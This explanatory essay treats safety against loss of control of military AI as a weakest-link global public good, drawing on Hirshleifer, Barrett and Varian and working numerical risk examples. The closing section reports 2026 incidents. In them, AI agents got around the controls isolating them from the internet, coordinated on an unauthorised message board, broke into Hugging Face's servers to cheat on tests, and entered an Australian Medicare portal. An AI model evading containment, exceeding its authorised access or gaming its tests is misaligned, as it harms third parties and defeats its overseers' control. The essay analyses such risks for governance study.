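# Safety against global AI catastrophe as a weakest-link public good

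## Public goods and loss of control of military AI

Armed forces are beginning to field AI systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, and a bad enough failure in one could harm countries that had no part in fielding it. Protection against such a failure fits economists' definition of a global public good, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Without a world government, such goods tend to be undersupplied. For some of them, the supply depends on whoever contributes least.

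Suppose three states each field an AI agent for cyber operations, a program that finds its own way into an opponent's networks and decides what to do once inside. Two of the states spend two years testing their agents. They run them against copies of real networks, cap the number of machines each may enter, and build a shut-off that works even if an agent doesn't respond to commands. The third state is in more of a hurry and skips most of this. If its agent then spreads beyond the target and nobody can recall it, hospitals and power grids in all three countries are at risk. The first two states' testing made their own agents safer, but it did nothing to make the third state's agent safer.

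Each of the three is a fielding state, meaning a state whose armed forces put an AI system into operational use. A fielding state's safety level is how much testing, restriction and oversight it applies to the system.

### Why protection from catastrophe is a public good

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, illustrates the two properties of a public good with star-gazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower doesn't reduce anyone else's, so the good is non-rival. If someone cuts the glare of the street lamps, the neighbours also get a darker sky and no one can stop them from enjoying it, so the good is non-excludable. Many goods have only one of these properties. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give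 the examples of ocean fish stocks, which are non-excludable but rival, and satellite networks, which are non-rival but excludable. A stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war have both properties.

The absence of an AI catastrophe is a public good because it is non-rival and, to a degree, non-excludable. If no military system causes a catastrophe this decade, Kenya escapes the harm along with the states that field such systems, and its safety does not reduce Norway's. Careful states also could not keep that safety to themselves. However, a country can partly shelter itself from a runaway cyber agent by cutting some of its networks off from the rest of the world, though it could hardly shelter itself from a nuclear exchange this way.

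Unlike the protection itself, the test engineers and computing time needed to produce it are scarce. One programme's use of them leaves less for another, and whoever controls them can refuse access. Defence ministries pay for them out of national budgets, so a state that fields military AI pays the full cost of its own testing but receives only its own share of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the core good from the resources that go into it. They add that many states could use safety knowledge at once, but that governments have a motive to keep it secret because it often also shows how to build more capable systems.

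That gap creates a temptation to free-ride, or enjoy a good that others provide. Within a country, the law can deal with this. Governments fund national defence, a public good, through taxes and sometimes staff it through conscription, because voluntary contributions would fall short. Nobody can tax or conscript states, so any arrangement among them has to be self-enforcing, as Barrett stresses in his chapter for the Task Force. Its members must find it in their own interest to join and comply.

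The hurried state in the example is not quite a free rider, however. It benefits from the other two states' care, since their agents are less likely to hit it, but their testing cannot substitute for its own the way one country's emissions cuts can substitute for another's. The scope for free riding depends on the aggregation rule, which turns separate contributions into the level of the good that everyone gets.

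The hurried state certainly creates an externality, a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it. In Barrett's example, Chinese authorities kept the first outbreak of SARS secret, so other countries lost the chance to defend themselves, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The International Health Regulations then in force required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the outbreak.

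### What loss of control means

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and the people responsible cannot stop or contain it in time. The wording follows a standard for defence operations in *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece published in Eurasia Review in October 2026. In the article's example, an operator finds bad data and suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second software agent keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them. The test is whether people could detect the problem, decide, intervene and confirm the effect before the harm occurred, and it does not require showing that the machine meant to disobey.

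Other definitions of loss of control are stricter or looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines it more loosely as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

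Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no consensus and proposed three degrees instead. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm, such as human extinction. The runaway shipment orders would normally be a deviation. A global public good is at stake only if the loss of control is at least bounded and the harm crosses many borders.

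An ordinary malfunction usually falls outside the definition. If a drone's navigation fails and it drops into a field, there is nothing left to stop. But a software fault can become loss of control if it keeps a powerful system doing the wrong thing and nobody can intervene. Stix and colleagues expect some losses of control to begin with what they call pure malfunctions, and others with misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with the intentions of its makers or users.

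In deliberate misuse, unlike loss of control, the system does what its commanders want. A government that orders an AI-guided attack on a city has control of its weapon, and more testing would not protect the city. The two categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people could cause loss of control by deciding to release highly autonomous systems, and a general who launches a self-spreading cyber agent that he knows he cannot recall has arguably both misused it and lost control of it. Defence documents also use "loss of control" for an adversary taking over a nuclear or autonomous weapon, but this is a failure of security, since the adversary then controls the weapon.

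Striking the wrong target is also distinct from loss of control. If a system authorized to strike missile launchers hits a bus, people die and someone may have committed a crime, but the operators can still ground the remaining aircraft. The error becomes loss of control if they try to ground the aircraft and fail, and the strikes continue.

Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds the scenarios only weakly plausible but supports continued monitoring of the capabilities that would contribute to them. Stix and colleagues think society is highly likely to face such a threat at some point, since pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved misalignment. Their argument is theoretical, and they decline to quantify the risk. Protection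 can be treated as a public good whichever view is right, but a negligible probability would justify only negligible spending on it.

### Which military uses could do global harm

The risk of losing control of an AI system depends heavily on where it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three relevant features of the setting: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what its users authorise it to do). These features distinguish higher-risk military uses from lower-risk ones fairly well.

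A single short-range munition with automated target recognition scores low on access. It can reach a few kilometres and explode once, and it cannot copy itself, so an error can cause no more direct physical damage than that one explosion. A mistaken strike might start a war that then grows. Such escalation is a serious danger, but it depends on human decisions along the way and has its own remedies.

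Autonomous cyber operations are close to the opposite case. A cyber agent needs network access and permission to run code to be useful. The software it learns to break into runs in many countries, and if it can also copy itself to new machines, shutting down the original achieves little. The three-state example uses a cyber agent for this reason.

Systems linked to nuclear command may have very narrow access and permissions but still be extremely critical. A program that only classifies radar returns cannot act directly, but its errors could contribute to a nuclear launch. If a false warning led to a launch, it is debatable whether this would count as loss of control, because a human would formally have made the decision. Under the time-based definition, it would count if the program had exceeded its authorised role and the officers had no real chance to check or override it before they had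 to act. If the program was merely wrong, and the officers had time to check the warning but believed it, the launch would be the catastrophic result of a bad recommendation, not a loss of control.

Highly capable general agents are the hardest to classify. An armed force might use one for planning, intelligence and supply together, with wide permissions in each. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists three conditions for catastrophic loss of control: the system can undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Such a military deployment would largely meet the third condition. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause such a loss of control. Agents have since taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests, though people contained them in the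 cases that Eurasia Review describes.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

Even an entirely selfish government has reasons to test its AI weapons. An unreliable weapon may kill the government's own troops or lose the battle, and a global catastrophe would hurt its citizens too. But a selfish government ignores the harm to other countries, which is an externality.

The comparison is easy to write down. Let *c* be the cost of a testing programme, *p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe, *L* the loss to the world if the catastrophe happens, *s* the share of that loss which falls on the fielding state, and *M* the value of the ordinary military failures that the programme prevents. Holding fixed what other states do, the fielding state gains from testing if

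*p* × *s* × *L* + *M* > *c*,

while the world as a whole gains if

*p* × *L* + *M* > *c*.

The fielding state's benefit can be much smaller than the world's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme costs 3 billion dollars and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The catastrophe would cost the world 2,000 billion, and 5% of that would fall on the fielding state, so the state's expected saving is 1 billion. If better reliability saves its forces another 1 billion, its total benefit is 2 billion, less than the programme costs, so it declines, although the world's total benefit would have been 21 billion. If reliability is instead worth 2.5 billion to its forces, its total benefit is 3.5 billion, so it runs the programme out of self-interest and other states are protected as a by-product.

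When a government tests military AI for its own benefit, it also protects other countries to the extent that the same tests serve both purposes. They often will, since commanders and the rest of the world both want to know that a system obeys a recall order. But a cyber agent that disables its target and then spreads to foreign hospitals has succeeded from a narrow military point of view. Tests of what a system does after its mission mostly protect people in other countries, so a selfish government has the least reason to pay for them.

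*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models competition between AI firms, bears on the share *s*. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and a common disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm considers only its own lost profits, not the disaster's other harms. Even so, if the danger is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race at full speed, because at least one would do better to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier still if the firms took any of society's losses into account. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model armed forces.

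### Where the idea comes from

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in several ways, not only by adding up, as economists had assumed. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. He thought that disasters come close to this rule, because a community's survival may then depend on each person doing his duty, and he offered this as an explanation of why people behave so unselfishly during disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, noted that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and suggested that this was partly because public goods differ in how contributions combine.

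Barrett applied the distinction to relations between states. His 2006 chapter treats disease eradication as a weakest-link good. His 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, on the incentives to supply global public goods, has one chapter on goods "that depend on the states that contribute the least", and others on goods that a single state can supply or that need the combined efforts of all.

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues extended the analysis to AI safety in general, applying three aggregation rules. Their institutions include the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under the weakest-link rule, they reason, unsafe development in any one place could create risks for everyone. They compare this with disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can begin anywhere. Their discussion of this rule is short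 and rests on that analogy, and they present the weakest-link approach as one of three that policymakers might combine.

Little has been written on extending the weakest-link rule further, to military AI, though there is work on separate parts of the problem. Todd Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applied the aggregation rules to defence well before current AI systems existed. Richard Danzig (2018), in *Technology Roulette*, written for the Center for a New American Security, discussed managing loss of control while many militaries pursue technological superiority. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI governance as a coordination failure and examines the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, but it uses a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, which is not a weakest-link game. In Fudenberg and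 Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold that advances by itself. Neither firm chooses how carefully to test, so the model can't be used to predict what happens when one tests less than the other.

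## How individual efforts combine into a public good

Street lighting fits economists' older assumption that contributions to a public good add up. If ten households each pay 100 dollars, the street gets 1,000 dollars' worth of lamps, the same as if one rich household paid most of that total. Under the other aggregation rules Hirshleifer described (he called them social composition functions), it matters who makes the effort.

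### The sea wall and the missile battery

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over the wall at any point, it floods the whole island, so a resident with a four-metre wall is no safer than a neighbour with a one-metre wall. The lowest wall determines how well everyone is protected, a relationship called the weakest-link rule. Anarchia has no government that could order the neighbour to build higher.

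Hirshleifer's contrasting example is missile defence. Several batteries ring a city and fire at one incoming nuclear missile. A single hit saves everyone in the city, a second adds nothing, and near misses are worthless. Only the best shot counts, so he called this the best-shot rule.

He also described more generally where each rule tends to apply. The weakest-link rule suits situations in which each person can make the group fail by neglecting his own part. The best-shot rule suits a community that needs one prize of overwhelming importance, which any member's effort might win. The older assumption, summation, still holds for many goods. If the residents of Anarchia ran pumps to drain the island after a flood, every litre pumped would lower the water by the same amount, whoever pumped it.

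### The formulas, with one set of numbers

Let *x*ᵢ be the contribution of person or state *i*, let *n* be the number of contributors, and let *X* be the level of the good that everyone gets. For military AI, *x*ᵢ is the safety level of state *i*. The three rules are:

Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

Weakest link: *X* = min *x*ᵢ

Best shot: *X* = max *x*ᵢ

Suppose three contributors supply 2, 5 and 9 units. The table shows the level of the good under each rule before and after one contributor adds one unit.

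| Contributions | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 9 (the smallest contributor adds one) | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 6, 9 (the middle contributor adds one) | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 10 (the largest contributor adds one) | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Under the summation rule, an extra unit does the same good whoever supplies it, so the group should get it from whoever can produce it most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contributor can raise the shared level, even if a unit costs him ten times what it costs the others. If three members contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the two larger contributions exceed the smallest by 3 and 7 units, and those 10 units have no effect on the shared level. Under the best-shot rule, the 7 units from the two smaller contributors have no effect.

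Larger changes in contributions can alter whose effort matters. If three contributors provide 2, 5 and 9 units, the smallest can raise the weakest-link level from 2 to 5 alone. Once contributions are 5, 5 and 9, the level rises further only if both of the lowest contributors add more. Under the best-shot rule, the middle contributor in the original example makes a difference only by adding more than 4 units and so overtaking the largest.

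The level of the public good can also depend on how a group divides its effort. If the same 16 units were split into equal shares of 5⅓, the weakest-link level would rise from 2 to 5⅓. If one contributor supplied all 16, the weakest-link level would be zero and the best-shot level would be 16. Under summation, the level is 16 however the units are divided.

Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because nobody can rely on someone else's effort. He found it worse under the best-shot rule than under summation, because everyone but the best contributor can stop contributing without reducing the supply.

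All of this assumes that contributions can be compared on a single scale. Sea walls can be compared by height, because height determines whether they keep the sea out. A safety programme for an AI weapon has several parts, and one state may test heavily but restrict little while another does the reverse. Treating each programme as a single number *x* is therefore a simplification, and it is not always obvious which of two states is the weakest link.

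### Rules between weakest link and summation

Few real cases are as extreme as Anarchia. Suppose low ridges cross the island. Water coming over the lowest wall then ruins the fields behind it, but only some of the water reaches the rest of the island. The lowest wall still matters most, but the heights of the other walls now matter too.

Hirshleifer gave a formula for such cases while correcting a mistake. One diagram in his 1983 article showed two contributors, A and B, with indifference curves, which are lines joining the combinations that a person finds equally good. In 1985 Hirshleifer explained that where A contributes less than B, A's curves must be exactly vertical, because extra effort by B neither helps A nor costs him anything. The faulty diagram, he added, came closer to describing cases between summation and weakest link. For these he proposed ranking the contributions from smallest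 to largest and giving each rank a weight:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is the smallest contribution, *x*₂ the next smallest, and so on. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it gives the weakest link. Weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between. He called the whole class descending-weight functions and devoted a 1984 working paper, *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, to them.

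With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give a total of 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. One more unit adds 1 if it comes from the smallest contributor, ½ if it comes from the middle one and ¼ if it comes from the largest. The ratios between the weights are informative, but the total means little by itself, since doubling all the weights would double it. Here, one unit from the smallest contributor adds as much as four from the largest.

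Each contributor's weight depends on his rank, so it changes when he overtakes someone. If the smallest contributor goes from 2 to 10 while the others stay at 5 and 9, his first 3 units count in full because he is still the smallest. The next 4 count half each because he is in the middle, and the last counts a quarter because he is the largest. His 8 extra units therefore raise the total by 3 + 2 + ¼ = 5¼, to 12.

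An intermediate rule of this kind is called a weaker-link rule. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the term in studying goods that several countries share and supply voluntarily. It shows that, for weaker-link goods, initially identical countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements that leave some of them better off and none worse off.

Under a weakest-link rule, a careful contributor has no reason to do more than the least careful one, however cheap the extra effort is. Under a weaker-link rule with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, from the smallest contribution to the largest, the extra effort can be worthwhile. If a unit from the smallest contributor costs more than four times as much as a unit from the largest, the group gets more for its money from the largest. So a government deciding whether to test its own AI systems more than a careless rival does needs at least a rough idea of how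 fast the weights fall.

The best-shot rule also has a less strict version, which *Transnational Public Goods* calls better-shot, where the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still add something. Strictly, Hirshleifer's missile batteries may belong here. If one battery has a 90% chance of hitting and another has an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one hits is 95%, so the worse battery adds five percentage points.

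### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

Barrett's 2006 chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods groups Hirshleifer's three rules as technologies of supply. In *Why Cooperate?* Barrett calls the corresponding goods single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, and adds two more kinds, mutual restraint and coordination on standards. The added kinds concern what states agree to do or not do rather than how their contributions combine, so one problem can fit two categories. For example, protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate effort because cuts in ozone-destroying emissions add up, but a complete ban on the chemicals is also mutual restraint.

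A single best effort is a good that one state, or a small group, can supply for everyone. Barrett's 2006 example is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccine. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both the Salk and the Sabin vaccines, which countries around the world then used. According to Barrett, the country that gains most from such a good has reason enough to pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. Suppose three countries would gain 60, 30 and 20. At a cost of 50, the first country would probably go ahead. At a cost of 80, none would do it alone, although together they would gain 110, so they would need an agreement to share the cost. European governments made such an agreement in 1953 to set up CERN, the particle-physics laboratory.

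The condition also helps to explain a gap in research on vaccines against tropical diseases. Rich countries gain little from these vaccines, so in Barrett's view the vaccines have to wait until the affected countries fund them jointly or development aid pays for them. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that even a state that would gain enough to pay alone may hold back in the hope that another will pay.

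Eradicating polio, unlike inventing the vaccine, is a weakest-link good because the disease has to disappear from every country. Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits such goods. A treaty binds only the states that choose to join, and a weakest-link good requires all of them. He suggests that this may be why the World Health Organization's constitution has an opt-out rule, under which health regulations bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them. The rule binds governments that do nothing, but a determined government can still refuse.

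Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, and it is probably his closest parallel to a runaway military AI system. A pathogen released in any one country endangers all the others. Each state gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention, and it cannot rely on other states to prevent attacks on their territory. He therefore expects states to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccine.

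Barrett's main example of an aggregate effort is limiting climate change, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The first cuts cost almost nothing, so most states will make some without any agreement. Each state stops when the next cut would cost it more than it would gain, although the world would gain much more. When one group of countries cuts its emissions, others may make the problem worse by cutting less, and polluting industries may move to them. Here Barrett does favour a treaty, if it gives states a reason to join and comply. His model is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with states that stay out and, since 1990, has paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. He thinks the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed because it had no comparable incentives.

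Anomaly accepts the comparison between the two treaties but finds it incomplete. Ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels were expensive to replace. Governments might therefore have written a weak climate treaty because a strong one would have cost them so much. The objection seems right, and it applies to any attempt to copy a successful treaty in a field where compliance costs more.

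Barrett's 2006 chapter again uses the ozone layer as its example of mutual restraint. All countries may be better off if everyone bans the harmful chemicals, but each may most prefer that everyone else ban them while it keeps using some. Signing an agreement does not remove that temptation, so Barrett regards enforcement as the institution's main task. Nuclear non-proliferation, another subject of *Why Cooperate?*, also depends on restraint.

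Coordination on standards is easier, because each state wants to do what the others do. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, requires air traffic controllers to know both English and the local language, and pilots on international flights to know at least one of the two. No airline would gain from using pilots the controllers can't understand, so the rule needs little enforcement. An international body is still useful for choosing the standard, since a poor standard can persist even when everyone would gain from changing it. Barrett's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists consider inferior to the alternatives.

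Anomaly argues that Barrett applies the framework too broadly when he extends it to human rights and bans on cloning. People disagree about whether a ban on therapeutic cloning would be a benefit at all, and Anomaly thinks the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as good, whatever their moral views. Protection from a global AI catastrophe easily meets that standard, but it is much less clear that governments would agree on how much military capability to give up for it.

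### States that nobody can compel

Hirshleifer's islanders also act without a government, so voluntary supply was part of the theory from the start. Barrett adds an explanation of how sovereign states can enforce cooperation on one another. A threat of punishment has to be severe enough that a state prefers to cooperate, and credible enough that the other states are better off carrying it out than letting the matter drop. Two states can often make threats that meet both conditions. If Canada and the United States agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does. With many states the threat weakens, because those that withdraw their own efforts lose more by doing so. After the United States declined to join the Kyoto Protocol, other countries implemented it anyway.

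This kind of punishment works especially badly under the weakest-link rule. In the earlier example with contributions of 2, 5 and 9, if the two larger contributors cut back to 2 in protest, the level stays at 2 and the smallest contributor loses nothing. They can hurt that contributor only by going below 2, which lowers their own protection just as much. Pressure on a careless state would have to come from measures other than cutting safety contributions, such as trade restrictions.

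Barrett also distinguishes goods that come in degrees from binary goods, which states either achieve or do not. Flood protection comes in degrees, since even a low sea wall keeps out small floods. Eradication is binary, because a disease that survives in one country is not eradicated. If the good in the example exists only when everyone contributes at least 4, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce nothing. Raising the 2 to 3 still produces nothing, but raising it to 4 produces the entire good.

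Barrett considers binary goods usually easier to supply than goods that come in degrees. In the case of eradication, the last country to eliminate the disease achieves eradication for everyone by its own effort, and every country can then stop vaccinating. Protection against loss of control of military AI comes in degrees. More testing can lower the probability of a catastrophe but is unlikely to bring it to zero, and states have to keep paying for precautions as long as they field such systems.

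Small and weak states also matter more when a public good needs every state's contribution. Anomaly notes that the world can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little, but it cannot eradicate polio while the virus circulates in either country. Every other country therefore has a selfish reason to care whether the weakest government can do its part.

In military AI, fewer states matter, because a state that fields no such systems cannot lose control of one. But any state that does field them might be able to cause the harm alone. In Jackson's 2011 interview *A Conversation With Scott Barrett*, Barrett said that some emerging technologies would affect everyone if just one country developed and deployed them, and asked who gets to decide. Hirshleifer's rules fit such technologies if the contributions measure safety instead of danger. Suppose a state's danger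 to the world is 10 minus its safety level. Safety levels of 2, 5 and 9 then become dangers of 8, 5 and 1. If the greatest single danger sets the risk for everyone, the risk is 8, and it comes from the state with the lowest safety level.

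## How far the least careful state sets the global risk

A ranking of states by danger picks out the worst of them, but the others add to the risk too. Suppose that three states each field systems that could cause a global catastrophe. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that state *i*'s systems cause one within ten years, and assume for now that the failures are independent and that no other state can contain them. The world escapes only if all three states keep control of their systems, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

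*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

For any number of states, the global risk is *R* = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where Π means multiplying together the (1 − *p*ᵢ) terms for all the states. This formula applies when many states deploy AI systems at once. In a race to a single decisive system, only the winner's care might matter.

### Three unequal states

Suppose three states have independent probabilities of 1%, 1% and 10% of causing a global AI catastrophe. The world avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.882, so the total risk is 11.8%. The table shows how various improvements would change that risk.

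| Change | Total risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | – |
| One careful state halves its risk to 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.45 |
| Both careful states eliminate their risk | 10.0% | 1.8 |
| The careless state goes from 10% to 8% | 9.8% | 2.0 |
| The careless state halves its risk to 5% | 6.9% | 4.9 |

Making the two careful states perfectly safe would reduce global risk less than cutting the careless state's risk by a fifth. To that extent, the weakest-link account is right that the careless state's behaviour matters most.

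The weakest-link model is less accurate about why the careless state matters. The total risk of 11.8% is much closer to the sum of the three states' risks (12%) than to the largest of them (10%). Cutting a state's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by a similar amount whether the state is careless (0.98 points) or careful (0.89 points). The careless state matters so much because it has ten points to remove, while the others have one each. It can probably also remove them with less effort, since it has not yet done the easy tests.

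These probabilities and those in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real state, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion about AI in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which asks a panel of experts for estimates over several rounds. The panel thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. However, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The estimates are also for types of risk, so they can't show which state's systems are the most dangerous.

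### Ten similar states

Suppose that ten states field such systems and each has a risk of 1%. The total risk is 9.6%, almost as high as before, although none of the ten is careless. A strict weakest-link rule would put it at 1%. Any state that halves its own risk lowers the total by 0.46 percentage points. When risks are small and similar, the total is close to the sum of the individual risks.

This also brings back free riding. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world 2,000 billion dollars, split equally among ten countries, and each state can halve the risk that it causes one by spending 3 billion on extra testing. A state that does so saves the world about 9 billion on average but saves itself only 0.9 billion, so a selfish state won't pay unless the testing also makes its weapons more useful. If all ten paid, the total risk would fall to 4.9% and each would save 9.3 billion on average,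 but each would do even better if only the other nine paid. Even without military rivalry, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if everyone cooperated.

Other states' care gives a state no reason to relax, because it does nothing to make that state's own agents safer. Free riding usually works differently. When several people pump water off a flooded field, for example, each has less reason to pump the more the others have pumped. If anything, other states' care makes a state's own care more valuable, because a precaution only makes a difference if no other state causes the catastrophe anyway. When the other states' combined risk is 10%, a state that halves its own risk of 1% lowers the total by 0.45 points. When their combined risk is 90%, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.05 points.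 At low levels of risk, other states' carelessness only slightly reduces the value of a state's own precautions, so it does little to justify neglecting them.

The discount also depends on a second catastrophe adding no harm to the first. That is true of extinction, but if a runaway agent disabled power grids for a month, a second one could do much more damage. For bounded losses of control like this, the expected losses from different states add up, as in the summation case.

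### From risks to safety levels

The weakest link looks more important if one measures changes in units of safety effort instead of points of risk. Suppose that a state with a safety level of zero has a 40% risk of causing a catastrophe, and that each extra unit of safety halves that risk. Three states with safety levels of 2, 5 and 9 then have risks of 10%, 1.25% and 0.08%, and the total risk is 11.2%. One more unit lowers the total by 4.9 percentage points if the least careful state supplies it, by 0.56 if the middle state does, and by 0.03 if the most careful state does.

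This is a weaker-link rule with very steep weights, since a unit of safety from the least careful state does about 140 times as much good as one from the most careful. The steepness comes from assuming that safety work has diminishing returns, which seems plausible. If each unit removed a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it would matter little which state supplied it. The weights also depend on how unequal the states are. If all three had a safety level of 5, a unit from any of them would do the same good.

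How closely the world follows a weakest-link rule is partly an empirical question. It depends on how much the states fielding AI systems differ in how careful they are, and outsiders can see little of how armed forces test their systems.

### Varian's model of system reliability

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of several programmers and administrators. In his model, agent *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort *x*ᵢ. The agent's expected payoff is

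*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *F* is the total, the smallest or the largest effort, depending on the rule, and *P* is the probability that the system works. More effort raises *P*, but by less and less.

When agents choose separately under the total-effort or best-shot rule, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the reliability, because nobody gains by doing more than that agent does. The agents could also all settle on a lower level of effort, but Varian considers the highest of the possible levels the natural outcome.

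In a simple form of *P*, each unit of effort cuts the probability of failure by the same proportion. An agent working alone then stops adding effort when that probability has fallen to *c*/*v*. If three agents have *c*/*v* ratios of 1%, 1% and 10%, the system fails with probability 1% under total effort and 10% under the weakest-link rule.

Military AI fits neither case exactly, because each state fields its own system instead of helping to maintain a shared one, and any of these systems can fail. With the same three ratios and the product formula, the careful states keep working until their own risk is about 1.1%, and the total risk is about 12%. In Varian's weakest-link case they would have stopped at 10%, since further effort would have been wasted. The most important practical difference between the two formulas seems to be that careful states relax to the careless state's level under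 a strict weakest-link rule but hardly relax at all under the product formula.

The formulas also differ on what happens when more agents join. In Varian's model, if agents' costs vary, a newcomer may have the lowest cost so far, which makes a total-effort system more reliable, or the highest, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable. If all agents are identical, adding more doesn't change weakest-link reliability. Under the product formula, adding agents always changes the total risk. If ten states each have a risk of 1%, adding an equally careful eleventh raises the total from 9.6% to 10.5%.

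Varian also found that, under total effort, a court can bring about the right amount of work by making whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, this strict liability generally falls short. The court should instead set a standard of due care and charge only those who fall below it, which also gives everyone a shared target. States answer to no such court, but a common minimum standard could still give them one.

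### AI agents that reached other countries' systems in 2026

All of this assumes that a failure in one state can harm others. In 2026, civilian AI agents repeatedly entered outside computer systems without authorisation, and some of those systems were abroad.

The largest known case began inside the American company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding the test answers. An independent investigation by the research institute METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised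 message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient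 records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the network, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

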